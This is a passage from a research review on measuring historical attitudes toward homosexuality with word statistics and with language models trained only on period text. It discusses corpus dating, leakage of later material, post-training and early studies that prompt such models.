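| Adjustment | 27% | 9% | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| Special topics | 20% | 56% | 4.3 | 20.7 |
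| Attitudes toward homosexuality | 7% | 19% | 1.5 | 7.0 |

Research on how to diagnose homosexuality almost vanished, as one would expect after the diagnosis was gone. The share of research on its causes halved, but the number of questions about causes per year hardly fell, because the field had nearly doubled in size. Psychologists mostly added new subjects instead of abandoning the search for a cause.

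These counts are not enough to date the change to 1973, because Morin's period includes the year after the vote and neither count covers 1975 to 1978. Watters also added many new categories, which may have inflated the growth in special topics. In addition, a study's research question doesn't show whether the study supported the illness model. Hooker's 1957 experiment would presumably count as a study of adjustment, although she designed it to challenge that model.

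Other work suggests that the illness framing faded unevenly. According to *A brief historic overview of sexual and gender diversity in neuroscience*, publications from 1971 to 1980 included research linking homosexuality to early brain damage and "latent homosexuality" to schizophrenia. *The diagnostic status of homosexuality in DSM-III* (1981) describes the category that replaced the old diagnosis in 1973 as a compromise between psychiatrists who thought homosexuality was always a disorder and those who thought it was a normal variant. *Mental health implications of sexual orientation* repeats a 1976 complaint that homosexuals had once been considered sick if they liked what they were, and were now considered sick if they did not. A 1976 journal article could therefore follow the official manual and still contain many words for illness.

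### How to test for a break at 1973

A direct test would need two dated collections, one of psychiatric and medical journals and one of newspapers or magazines, with separate scores for each year from about 1955. Researchers could apply the pathologization index, the share of nearby words that come from a list of illness words, to "homosexual" and "homosexuality". They would also have to include "gay" and "lesbian", because if clinicians who rejected the diagnosis switched to those words, tracking only "homosexual" would make the profession's attitudes appear unchanged.

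In a medical journal, nearly every subject appears near words like "symptom". The score therefore needs a comparison, and the obvious candidates are "fetishism" and "exhibitionism", which stayed in the psychiatrists' manual. The quantity to follow would be the illness score for homosexuality minus the average score for these two. A standard model for detecting a break is

$$y_t = a + b(t-1974) + cD_t + dD_t(t-1974) + e_t$$

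where y_t is that difference in year t, and D_t is 0 up to 1973 and 1 from 1974, the first full year after the vote. The coefficient b is the yearly trend before the vote, c is the sudden jump in 1974, d is the change in the yearly trend afterward, and e_t is random variation. If b were −0.2 and c were −3, for example, the share of illness words near the labels, relative to the comparison terms, would have been falling by 0.2 percentage points a year and then dropped by three points at once.

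Researchers should also fit the model with the break at each year from 1965 to 1980. If 1970 fitted better than 1974, the protests at the association's meetings, or something else at the time, would be a better explanation than the vote. The best of the 16 years will fit well partly by chance, so it would have to pass a stricter test than a year chosen in advance.

The analysis should probably stop in 1981, when doctors first reported AIDS, or leave out articles about AIDS. *Trend analysis of medical publications about LGBT persons* sorted 21,728 publications from 1950 to 2007 by topic and found that 31.78% concerned HIV, AIDS or other sexually transmitted infections. The vocabulary of such articles would hide any decline in the language of the old diagnosis. Stopping in 1981 leaves only eight years after the vote, so the test could detect a large jump but might well miss a gradual change.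 Someone would also have to read a sample of passages from each year to separate denials such as Hooker's from assertions.

Parts of this can already be done. *In our own words* (2022) tracked 300 psychoanalytic terms through an archive of the field's journals by counting the articles that used each one. It grouped the articles into five-year periods, which are too coarse to date a change to 1973. Psychoanalysts also led the opposition to removing the diagnosis, so their journals would probably show a later change than other psychiatric journals.

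## How models restricted to period text are built, and where the present leaks in

Word vectors turn old writing into scores, whereas a period model generates text, so a researcher can type the start of a sentence about same-sex relations and read how the model completes it. The completion is evidence about the old text only if the training included nothing later, and later material can enter at every stage of building the model.

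The best-documented period model is TypewriterLM. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe how they built it from English text dating from 1700 to 1913. It has 7.24 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a larger model with 13 billion parameters, trained on text from before 1931.

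### Gathering and dating the text

TypewriterLM's corpus has about 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and 97.7% of them come from digitised books in Harvard Library's collections. The rest include British Library books, parliamentary debates, Royal Society papers and reports of trials at the Old Bailey in London. The trial reports make up only 0.07% of the corpus. Talkie's corpus of 260 billion tokens is more varied, with newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions as well as books. Both models learn from what libraries kept, so their training text has gaps where favourable writing about homosexuality was not preserved.

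Every item needs a reliable date, and library catalogues do not always give one. Luo and colleagues filtered the Harvard books by the main date in each catalogue record. That date is the year of printing for a single book, but for a journal or another series it may be the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can pass a 1913 filter.

At least two facts got into TypewriterLM this way. When asked, the model gave 1918 as the year the Republic of Czecho-Slovakia was founded, which the researchers traced to *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because the corpus included a late volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, a series that began in 1789.

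The same mistake would do more damage in a model with a 1973 cutoff, because much of the psychiatric argument took place in journals. The *American Journal of Psychiatry* began in 1844 under another name. A filter that dated every volume to 1844 would let in all the later ones, including those published after psychiatrists had stopped calling homosexuality a disorder. Similarly, the diagnostic manual DSM-II came out in 1968, but later printings contain the entry as revised after the 1973 vote. A safer rule would use the latest date that any part of a volume could have, though it would discard some period text.

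### Scanning errors and later additions

Old books reach a corpus through optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts images of pages into text. It makes many mistakes with worn type and complicated layouts. Luo and colleagues kept only Harvard books with OCR quality scores above 92, rejoined words that the software had split at line breaks, and dropped fragments that were mostly capitals or symbols.

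Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, a model trained on ordinary OCR text reached only 30% of the performance of a model trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription tools built on language models make fewer errors, but the team found that these tools sometimes insert modern facts into the old text. The team is therefore developing its own OCR system for historical documents.

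Libraries and publishers also add material to old books. Luo and colleagues wrote rules to remove ownership stamps, catalogue numbers, donor notes, web addresses and editors' credits. TimeCapsuleLLM, a smaller model trained on London text from 1800 to 1875, produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". That phrase is harmless, but an editor writing a preface to a reprint of Krafft-Ebing today would almost certainly explain that psychiatrists no longer consider homosexuality a disease, and the catalogue might still date the reprint to the 1890s.

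To catch such additions, talkie's developers trained a classifier to recognise short word sequences that do not belong before 1931 and used it to filter out whole documents, but it missed some additions. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936 and what he had signed, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed several of his New Deal laws. It got some details wrong, such as dating the Emergency Banking Act to 1935 instead of 1933. The announcement attributes this answer to the 13-billion-parameter model in one place and to an earlier, smaller version in another. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the larger model also reproduces details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

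### Tokenizer and pretraining

A tokenizer splits text into tokens. Most developers build one by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches the size they want. A tokenizer built on present-day text would have single tokens for common modern words, so its vocabulary alone would reflect modern usage. Luo and colleagues avoided this by building a new tokenizer, with 32,000 tokens, from their own corpus. "Homosexual" was so rare before 1913 that such a tokenizer probably splits it into several pieces.

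Pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, then works as it does for any language model, except that the supply of old text is limited. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on 140 billion tokens by going through their corpus about 2.6 times. The model is weak by current standards. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending for a description of an everyday situation, it chose correctly 36% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Talkie scored 50%, about the same as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. Qwen3-4B, a modern model smaller than either period model, scored 66%.

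Some of this gap comes from the wording of the test. Luo and colleagues selected questions on fairly timeless subjects, such as cooking and fishing, and rewrote about 2,000 of them in 1800s prose. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. A model trained on period text may likewise answer a question about same-sex relations poorly because the question is worded in present-day English.

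### Post-training on period answers

Post-training needs example questions and answers, and hardly any exist from before 1913 in the right form. Newly written ones would bring modern language straight back in. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues devised what they call lexically grounded instruction tuning. They drew each answer from a passage in a period document, and a program rejected any answer that contained words from elsewhere. In symbols, an answer y based on a passage p is acceptable only if

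$$\text{words}(y) \subseteq V(p) \cup A$$

where V(p) is the set of words in the passage and A is a short list of grammatical words such as "the", "this" and "thou". The program also made allowances for word endings and OCR errors.

The team made two sets of examples this way. For the smaller set, a language model ranked the candidate answers by quality, and the researchers kept the best 1,000. Claude Opus, a modern model from Anthropic, wrote a question for each, and people checked the results for anachronisms. The researchers added 30 longer dialogues, half from sources such as catechisms and Dickens and half from parliamentary debates. For the larger set, they trained TypewriterLM itself to write a question for a given answer. A language model then removed incoherent pairs, leaving 287,860.

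The restriction did not reduce performance much. On 376 prompts, the version trained on the smaller set won 46.5% of its head-to-head comparisons with GPT-1900, another period model, whose developer had used answers that modern models wrote freely.

An answer can pass the vocabulary check and still change the meaning of its source. If an old passage reads, "No honest man defends this abominable practice," the answer "An honest man defends this practice" would pass, although it reverses the author's judgment. Such reversals are probably rare in answers drawn directly from old documents. Bias in selection is a more likely problem, because a modern model was used to select which old passages made good answers. If it ranked angry or dogmatic passages low, the finished assistant would be milder than its sources. Luo and colleagues do not report a test for this.

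### A modern model as judge

Talkie's post-training began with period material too. Levine and colleagues extracted questions and answers from books with a regular structure, including etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides. They then had talkie answer a range of newly written prompts and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the answers. They trained talkie on pairs of answers using direct preference optimisation, which makes the answer the judge preferred more probable and the other less so. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

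Levine and colleagues concede that this process inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. As a stylistic example, they report that after the training a smaller version answered in the numbered lists typical of internet articles.

Values could enter in the same way. Suppose talkie gives two answers to a question about divorce, one calling it a sin against God and the other weighing the interests of husband and wife. Both could come from a book of 1910. If the judge finds the second more helpful, training will make such answers more common, even though the judge was asked only to rate how well each answer followed instructions. Over thousands of prompts, a slight preference could turn a minority view of 1910 into the model's usual one. No filter for anachronisms would catch this, because neither answer contains a modern fact or phrase.

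No one has measured how far this happened to talkie. The obvious check is to give the same moral prompts to the base model and the assistant, which share a corpus and differ only in post-training. The base model is harder to question, but the judge did not influence it.

### Testing the cutoff

Luo and colleagues tested for leaks with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, which they took from Wikipedia's timelines. Their first test measures how improbable a model finds a description of each event. For every token in the description, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the negative logarithm of that probability is larger when the token is less expected. Adding these up gives the negative log-likelihood, or NLL, from which the researchers calculate bits per byte:

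$$\text{BPB} = \frac{\text{NLL}}{\ln 2 \times \text{length in bytes}}$$

Dividing by ln 2 converts the total into bits, and a byte is roughly one letter. The measure uses bytes because different models split the same text into different tokens, so scores per token would not be comparable. For a 60-byte description with an NLL of 50, the score is 50 ÷ (0.693 × 60), or about 1.20. With an NLL of 67, it is about 1.61.

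TypewriterLM's base model averaged 1.24 for events up to its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. Talkie's averages were 1.14 and 1.61. Scores for Llama 3.1, a modern model, stayed fairly flat across the decades. These results are good evidence that most later text was kept out of the training data, but an average over hundreds of events would barely change if a few leaked volumes lowered the scores for some of them.

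The second test consisted of direct questions to the models about 1,744 of the events. Under the strict standard, an answer had to give the right year and some correct information that was not in the question. The relaxed standard did not require the year.

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
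| Talkie, after post-training | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger set of examples | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM recalled no later events, but it could not recall earlier ones either, so its zeros don't show that its corpus is free of later text. Talkie recalled some information on nine later events, and TypewriterLM on seven. These counts are small, but TypewriterLM missed most of the events its corpus should cover, so that corpus may well contain more late text than its answers indicate.

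Both tests check for facts. Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after 1913 may also have leaked into TypewriterLM, and that finding them would require eliciting particular answers and judging them. Leaked values are the more serious risk for a study of attitudes to homosexuality. A misdated journal could pass on the opinion behind the American Psychiatric Association's vote even if the model never mentions the vote.

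### A cutoff is not a viewpoint

A model trained on text from before 1931 does not write like someone living in 1930, because its corpus spans more than a century and ordinary pretraining does not set which year it should treat as the present. The historian Benjamin Breen, who tried out talkie before its release, reports in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* that it sometimes named Herbert Hoover as the current president, which would be right for 1930. Another time it answered that "the current President of the United States is Mr. Buchanan" and that Lincoln was expected to succeed him, which fits the winter of 1860–61.

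Breen also asked talkie "what year is it?" 100 times, and the median answer was around 1860. The corpus may not be the only reason. One of the etiquette manuals used in post-training dates from 1859, and Breen thinks such books pulled the assistant toward the Victorian period, while the base model handles the 1920s well. Prompt phrasing also affects which period the output resembles. When he asked for a poem in more modern language, talkie's reply resembled verse from the 1920s, and an eighteenth-century tone produced an older rhyme scheme.

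TypewriterLM's definitions of single words show the same mixture. It described a "train" as passenger or freight cars behind a locomotive, but a "coach" as a covered vehicle drawn by two horses.

A model trained on text up to a cutoff year also learns from much older writing, which complicates any question about same-sex relations. A model with a 1973 cutoff, for example, would have both Blackstone and Kinsey in its training text. A prompt that mentions "unnatural offences" will tend to draw on legal and religious writing of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, while one that uses "homosexual" can draw only on text from the 1890s onward, much of it medical. Two prompts about the same conduct might therefore get judgments from different generations, and neither would be the judgment of the cutoff year.

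When asked about its occupation, age and home in 70 trials, talkie usually answered as a man, often in London, and as a physician, a journalist or a gentleman. These are roughly the kinds of people who published most of the period text.

### Modern models told to write as if in the past

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have asked whether a modern model could imitate historical prose instead. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o passages from books published from 1905 to 1914 and told it to continue them in the same style. They compared it with GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, and used a separate program trained to date prose to estimate when each continuation was written.

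The researchers compared the estimated dates with those for genuine passages using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. GPT-1914 scored 0.006 and GPT-4o scored 0.310. Showing GPT-4o 20 examples instead of one did not help; it scored 0.350. After further training on about 2,000 period passages, the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.002.

Human readers were harder to fool. The researchers chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as the disease beriberi, and trained GPT-4o-mini on questions that the passages answered. They showed expert readers four answers to the same question and asked which one came from a period source. If the imitations had been perfect, readers would have chosen each answer about 25% of the time. They picked the genuine passage 56% of the time, the specially trained model's answer 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and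 the ordinary GPT-4o-mini's 4%.

In an earlier attempt that had gone badly, experts judged whether single answers were plausible for 1914. They agreed 79% of the time, but much of that agreement could have been chance, because they chose "plausible" more often than not. They found it particularly hard to decide how prejudiced an answer should be. Anyone judging whether a simulated opinion about homosexuality was hostile enough for its date would face the same difficulty.

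Models have improved a great deal since then. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) tests models on 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a context, such as that of an American fashion writer in the 1870s. In one kind of test, the models answer in their own words. Claude models score the answers, in harder cases by comparing them with genuine and wrong ones, and another program estimates the date that the style suggests.

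| Model | Filling in missing text | Writing in a given setting | Knowledge and inference | Dating error in years (positive = too modern) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, after post-training | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 79.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | −1.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4.0 |

On the writing questions, genuine period answers would average about 90, so even the best models fall well short. Their scores also depend on the setting they are given. GPT-5.4's writing score fell from 68.0 to 54.3 when the questions came with the wrong settings.

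The other test compares the probabilities a model assigns to the genuine answer and to several wrong ones, without asking it to write anything. Talkie's base model came first among the seven tested. The most informative comparison is with a model of the same design trained on web text. Talkie gave the genuine answer the highest probability for 39.5% of the missing passages, against 18.2% for the web model, and for 24.9% of the writing questions, against 13.6%.

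Given these results, the two kinds of model suit different purposes. A modern model can reason about what a person of the time would have written and compose one convincing reply. Researchers studying attitudes also need to know how common a judgment was. A period model's probabilities are more relevant to that question, though *Chronologic* found none accurate enough yet to rely on.

Modern models also tend to exaggerate the differences between past and present. The researchers found "thee" and "thou" in dialogue where they did not belong, and women who were too pious. No one has tested this directly for attitudes toward homosexuality, but modern models asked for a psychiatrist's opinion of it in 1955 might likewise give harsher and more uniform answers than psychiatrists of the time would have, because their training text includes decades of later writing about how prejudiced those psychiatrists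 were.

### Which models come nearest to 1973

Economic historians at the universities of Zurich and Cologne built Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion parameters each. According to daily.dev's summary of the project page, the team trained them on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs at 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. The summary describes the models as unable to draw on later information because it is not in their training data, which is true only if the filtering was perfect. The TypewriterLM and talkie teams both found that their own filtering was imperfect. In Broadstreet's *History LLMs*, the Ranke team says such a project needs systematic checks for anachronism.

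StoriesLM comes closer in date, but it is an encoder like BERT, which estimates the probability of a missing word in a sentence and does not write text. Suproteem Sarkar trained the first version on American newspaper articles from 1900, then continued one year at a time to 1963, keeping a copy after each year. Because each copy's training ended with its latest year, it probably leans toward its own time more than talkie does.

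The second version of *StoriesLM* extends much later. Sarkar (2024) describes it as 125 models trained on "an expanding sequence of historical language data", and the series includes *StoriesLM v2 1950* and *StoriesLM v2 2012*. If there is again one model per year starting in 1900, the series runs to 2024 and includes models for 1972 and 1973. The 1972 model would be the safer choice, because text from all of 1973 would include news of the psychiatrists' vote that December.

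| Model | What it does | Parameters | Latest cutoff before the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | Writes text | 7.24 billion | 1913 |
| Talkie | Writes text | 13 billion | 1930 |
| Ranke-4B | Writes text | 4 billion | 1946 |
| StoriesLM, first version | Fills in missing words | 0.11 billion | 1963 |
| StoriesLM, second version | Fills in missing words | 0.1 billion | 1972, if the series is yearly |

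A researcher could give the 1972 model the sentence "Homosexuality is a" followed by a blank, and compare the probabilities of "disease", "sin" and "crime". The answer would be a single word, undistorted by post-training, from a very small model that could not give reasons or respond to an objection.

No model that writes text appears to have a cutoff in or near 1973, although a small one may have gone unnoticed. Luo and colleagues list several families of models with yearly cutoffs, made mostly for financial research, but the earliest cutoff among them is 2000. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* describes another series, trained on web text, with monthly cutoffs starting in 2013. That leaves a gap between Ranke-4B's last cutoff, in 1946, and 2000.

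Copyright is probably the main reason developers don't use later text. Levine and colleagues chose the end of 1930 because American works published up to then are in the public domain. That cutoff advances one year each January, so under present law the last works from 1972 still under copyright will enter the public domain in 2068. Developers also have little need for later text to get enough data. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, several times what they have used so far.

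Developers can still use text from after 1930, as Ranke-4B and StoriesLM show. Some of this later text is free of copyright, but it is unrepresentative. Works of the federal government have no copyright in the United States, so a developer could use the Senate's 1950 report *Employment of Homosexuals and Other Sex Perverts in Government*. Court decisions are also free of copyright, and courts mostly dealt with homosexuality as an offence. A corpus of copyright-free text from the 1950s and 1960s would therefore contain plenty of legal and official condemnation but much less of the psychiatric dispute.

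A developer could instead license books and journals, or train on copyrighted text and accept the legal risk. Even then, there would have to be a lot of later material, or it would need extra weight in training, to change the model much. Adding 10 billion tokens from 1931–1972 to talkie's 260 billion would make the new text less than 4% of the total, and a model with a 1972 cutoff would still have learned mostly from people who died before Kinsey published.

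## What period models say about same-sex relations

Little direct evidence exists on what period models write about homosexuality. Only one study appears to have asked such a model a standard set of moral questions on the subject, and it does not print the answers. Another counts how often same-sex couples appear in generated text, by decade, but it used modern models with extra training on old novels. Both studies are most useful for showing how hard it is to question models on this subject.

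### Twelve old survey questions

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, compared talkie, whose training text ends in 1930, with GPT-5.5, a modern model from OpenAI. They turned twelve opinion-poll questions into unfinished sentences and had each model complete them with a judgment and a reason. One sentence was about same-sex relations and another was about employing an openly homosexual teacher. The other ten covered married women's paid work, contraception, the death penalty, spanking, euthanasia, abortion, interracial marriage, premarital sex, women in high political office and police permits for guns.

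Eight of the twelve questions came from Gallup polls that began between the mid-1930s and 1969, and four came from the General Social Survey. The two on homosexuality are almost certainly from the General Social Survey, since Gallup's series on gay relations starts only in 1977. The researchers ranked the General Social Survey's questions by how much Americans' answers had changed since the first wave, and looked for candidates among those with the largest changes. This method favours questions about homosexuality and makes an old model more likely to disagree with a new one, so the twelve questions cannot show how much moral opinion in general has changed since 1930.

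Each sentence had to stop just before the judgment and contain no moral wording. A 1969 Gallup question about whether premarital sex was wrong became "For a man and a woman to have relations before they are married is". The researchers tried two to five versions of each sentence on the model before choosing one.

The researchers prompted the model in two steps. They first told it to complete the sentence with a one-word judgment. Then they put that word into the sentence, added "The reason is that", and had the model continue in at most twelve words. They used two steps because a single prompt ending in "because" led talkie to repeat its judgment as the reason. Adding an instruction to avoid circular reasoning did not help, and words from the instruction appeared in the answers.

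Because the task is split, the second step produces a reason for whatever word the first step drew, whether "improper" or "harmless". The reasons may show how period writers defended a judgment, but not why the model produced that judgment.

For each sentence, the researchers made 25 random draws, in which the model picks each word with the probability it has assigned to that word. They added one greedy draw, in which the model always takes the most probable word, so that others could reproduce a result. The draws had a most common judgment, but the reasons hardly ever repeated, so the researchers read the draws and chose one as the reference answer. It had to be coherent and neither empty nor circular. They preferred answers that took the majority side, made sense to a present-day reader and were ones a participant had some chance of guessing. They did not edit the wording.

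These criteria suit the guessing game the researchers needed answers for. They suit a study of attitudes less well, because an answer that people today can guess is likely to match what they expect of 1930. A single reference answer also hides how divided the draws were. If 15 of 25 draws were condemnations, the reference answer would be one too, although the 95% interval around that 60% runs from about 41% to 77%. The paper describes the answers on euthanasia and spanking as two-sided, but gives no counts for any subject.

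### Ten disagreements out of twelve

The two models gave opposing reference answers to ten of the twelve questions. Yakura and colleagues do not name the two exceptions, and they print talkie's answers on only three subjects. Talkie called both the death penalty for murder and the spanking of children "justifiable". It completed the sentence on interracial marriage with "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

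The paper does not print either model's answer on same-sex relations or on the homosexual teacher, or give the address of the experiment's source code. Talkie may well have condemned both, but a tally of ten disagreements out of twelve doesn't establish that, because the two exceptions could be any of the twelve. Even a printed answer can be hard to classify. "Unsuccessful", for example, is a prediction about how a marriage will turn out, and a model could produce it from text whose writers had no moral objection to the marriage.

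In 94 of its 300 initial draws (31%), GPT-5.5 commented on the question without taking a position. The researchers then restricted its first step to two options, one for each side. Some of the ten disagreements may therefore depend on a choice that GPT-5.5 would not otherwise have made. The paper does not break the 94 draws down by subject, so it is unclear whether any of them concerned homosexuality.

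Yakura and colleagues checked the direction of talkie's answers against the oldest available poll on each Gallup question. The answers matched the polls on five of eight questions, or five of seven without abortion, where the old poll had asked about a specific case. Coin tosses would do at least as well 36% of the time with eight questions and 23% with seven. Some of the polls also date from decades after talkie's cutoff. The researchers seem right to treat the result as evidence about the model's "voice" rather than as a test against the opinion of its own era. The check also leaves out the General Social Survey questions, which almost certainly include both of those on homosexuality.

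It is also unclear whether they questioned the base model or the assistant that Levine and colleagues released. One appendix of the paper describes the historical model as having no instruction tuning, while another refers to the "instruction-tuned Talkie system" in the experiment. If the judgments came from the assistant, they are partly a product of 2026, because a modern model judged its answers during post-training.

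Yakura and colleagues used the reference answers in an experiment with 240 adults in the United States and Britain. Each participant talked with one of the two models and guessed how it had completed four of the sentences. Before and after, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people valued being kind, honest and good. Their average rating for people of 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the talkie group and from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group. This suggests that talkie's answers can lower people's opinion of the past, but the experiment didn't test whether those answers represent the past fairly.

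### Modern models trained on old bestsellers

Fine-tuning a modern model, which means training it further on a small set of period texts, takes less computation. Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, using BookPAGE, a corpus of 593 bestselling novels from 1950 to 2019. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral 8x7B separately on each decade's novels, producing 21 versions.

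They then gave each version sentences to complete, 50 times each. One began, "My friend is a woman, she just got engaged to". In another, a male coworker at an office party "introduced everyone to his partner, who is". GPT-4 classified the sex of the fiancé or partner in each completion. The researchers checked 50 of GPT-4's classifications of various kinds by hand, and 46 were correct.

The paper's abstract reports that references to same-sex relationships rose from 0% to 10% between the 1980s and the 2000s, "mirroring growing LGBTQ+ visibility". Those figures come from one model, Llama 3, and one prompt, the sentence about the engaged woman. None of the 50 completions for the 1980s version mentioned a same-sex relationship, and five of the 50 for the 2000s version did. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The paper's significance tests compare kinds of answer within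 a prompt, not answers across decades.

The appendix gives the results for all three models. The table shows the share of completions that GPT-4 counted as same-sex couples.

| Sentence | Model | 1950s | 1980s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman "engaged to" | Llama 3 | 2% | 0% | 10% | 12% |
| | Gemini | 2% | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| | Mixtral | 16% | 4% | 24% | 22% |
| Man "engaged to" | Llama 3 | 2% | 0% | 12% | 22% |
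| | Gemini | 6% | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| | Mixtral | 2% | 6% | 12% | 34% |
| Woman's "partner" | Llama 3 | 74% | 64% | 76% | 74% |
| | Gemini | 50% | 52% | 50% | 40% |
| | Mixtral | 50% | 48% | 50% | 72% |
| Man's "partner" | Llama 3 | 64% | 76% | 60% | 76% |
| | Gemini | 62% | 72% | 62% | 62% |
| | Mixtral | 50% | 62% | 60% | 72% |

The engagement sentences support part of the researchers' case. In all three models, same-sex couples are more common in the 2010s version than in the 1950s version, for both men and women. For engaged men, the increase in Llama 3 and Mixtral is too large to attribute to chance, so something in the novels evidently changed the output.

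In the "partner" sentences, Gemini's 1950s version gave a man a male partner 62% of the time, the same rate as its 2010s version. Bestsellers of the 1950s are unlikely to have depicted male couples that often. People today often say "partner" for someone in a same-sex couple, and the models had learned that use from modern text before they were trained on the novels, which may explain the figure. Some completions may also have described business partners. GPT-4 recorded only the partner's sex, so a man's male business partner could have been counted as a romantic one. Either way, the high figures are not evidence about the attitudes of the 1950s.

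The contrast between the two kinds of sentence suggests that fine-tuning on period text adds to what a model learned from modern text without replacing it. Novels of the 1950s are full of engagements between men and women, so fine-tuning gave the models plenty of examples to follow. The novels probably contain few unmarried couples who call each other partners, and there the models relied on their earlier training on modern text. That earlier training is therefore most likely to shape a model's output on subjects that period writers avoided, and homosexuality is one of the main ones.

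Other completions show the same thing. When prompted about a gender-neutral friend who had just become engaged, Gemini's 1980s version wrote of someone who wanted an unconventional pronoun "such as ey, em or sie". Another of its completions described clothes with a "sassy 90s vibe". This was partly due to the prompt, which described a friend who "identifies as gender-neutral", a phrase that no novel of the period is likely to contain.

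Madhusudan and colleagues argue that the novels, not the models' earlier training, account for the results, because three models with different designs ended up with similar patterns. They also show that fine-tuning made the models use many more names from the 1950s novels. The names are good evidence that the models absorbed the books, but they don't show that the models lost what they had learned from earlier text. The similarity between the models is weaker evidence, because all three were first trained on much the same modern text. Levine and colleagues point out that modern models are closely related through their training on the web, so results from three of them are not independent evidence.

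Even a perfect version of this experiment would measure how often same-sex couples appear, not whether writers approved of them. A 1955 novel might include a gay character only to make him the villain. An engagement between two women would have made little sense to most novelists before same-sex marriage was a realistic prospect, whatever they thought of lesbians.

### Isolated answers

Anyone can ask talkie about homosexuality, and some of Yakura and colleagues' participants did. One asked, "Is homosexuality permitted?" The paper doesn't include the reply, which would be hard to interpret anyway. Sex between men was a crime in Britain and throughout the United States in 1930, so "no" would be a correct statement of the law and wouldn't necessarily express a moral view.

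Nobody appears to have published a systematic set of answers on homosexuality from talkie, Ranke-4B or any other period model. Individual answers may well have appeared in demonstrations and discussion threads, but each would be one response to one prompt, probably picked because somebody found it striking. Press coverage doesn't fill the gap. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* calls the model "amazingly well-read, and yet full of bad ideas" without identifying those ideas.

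A period model can take a word in an older sense than the user intended, which would also affect questions about sex. In an online discussion headed *Talkie*, a user asked the model about the future of computers, and it answered about office workers who do calculations for a living. Asked about "digital computers", talkie explained that these were people who worked with their fingers alone. Both answers are sensible, because a computer was a person in 1930 and "digital" could refer to fingers, but neither would alert a reader who did not know the older senses.

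### Choosing words the old text contains

The vocabulary of sex has changed, so a period model may misread a modern prompt. In older English, "intercourse" often meant conversation or trade, "relations" could be relatives or business dealings, and a man who "made love" to a woman might only be courting her. Yakura and colleagues had a similar problem with a sentence about abortion. Their first version, about a woman ending a pregnancy, produced completions about childbirth, so they added the word "deliberately". They noticed the mistake because the completions made no sense as judgments of abortion. A misreading of "relations between two men" might be harder to notice, because a writer could also call a business relationship improper.

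Explicit wording avoids this, but each phrase still draws on particular kinds of old text. The table lists some possible wordings. The problems in the last column are predicted from the history of the words, and nobody has tested them on a period model.

| Wording | Likely sources before 1931 | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "Unnatural offences" | Law reports, newspapers | The phrase already condemns |
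| "Homosexuality" | Medical and psychological books | Favours answers about causes and treatment |
| "Sexual inversion" | Medical books, a few novels | May also cover men who seemed feminine and women who seemed masculine |
| "Sexual relations between two men" | Few texts of any kind | Little text to draw on, so answers may be erratic |
| "A devoted friendship between two women" | Letters, memoirs, novels | The answer may concern friendship only |

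No single wording is neutral, so a study should use several and report each result separately. If talkie condemned "unnatural offences" in nearly every draw and "a devoted friendship between two women" in almost none, the average would be a condemnation rate of about half, which matches neither result. The difference between the two would be more informative, because it would suggest that writers in the model's training text accepted affection between women as long as nobody mentioned sex.

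Small changes in a prompt's grammar can also affect whether the model gives a judgment. When Yakura and colleagues began the sentence on married women's work with a verb ending in "-ing", the model continued with another verb and gave no judgment, whatever the instructions. They rejected wordings that didn't produce a judgment. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it makes the model seem to give judgments more often than it would with prompts chosen at random. A study of attitudes should report how often the model gave no judgment.

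### From a likely continuation to a view

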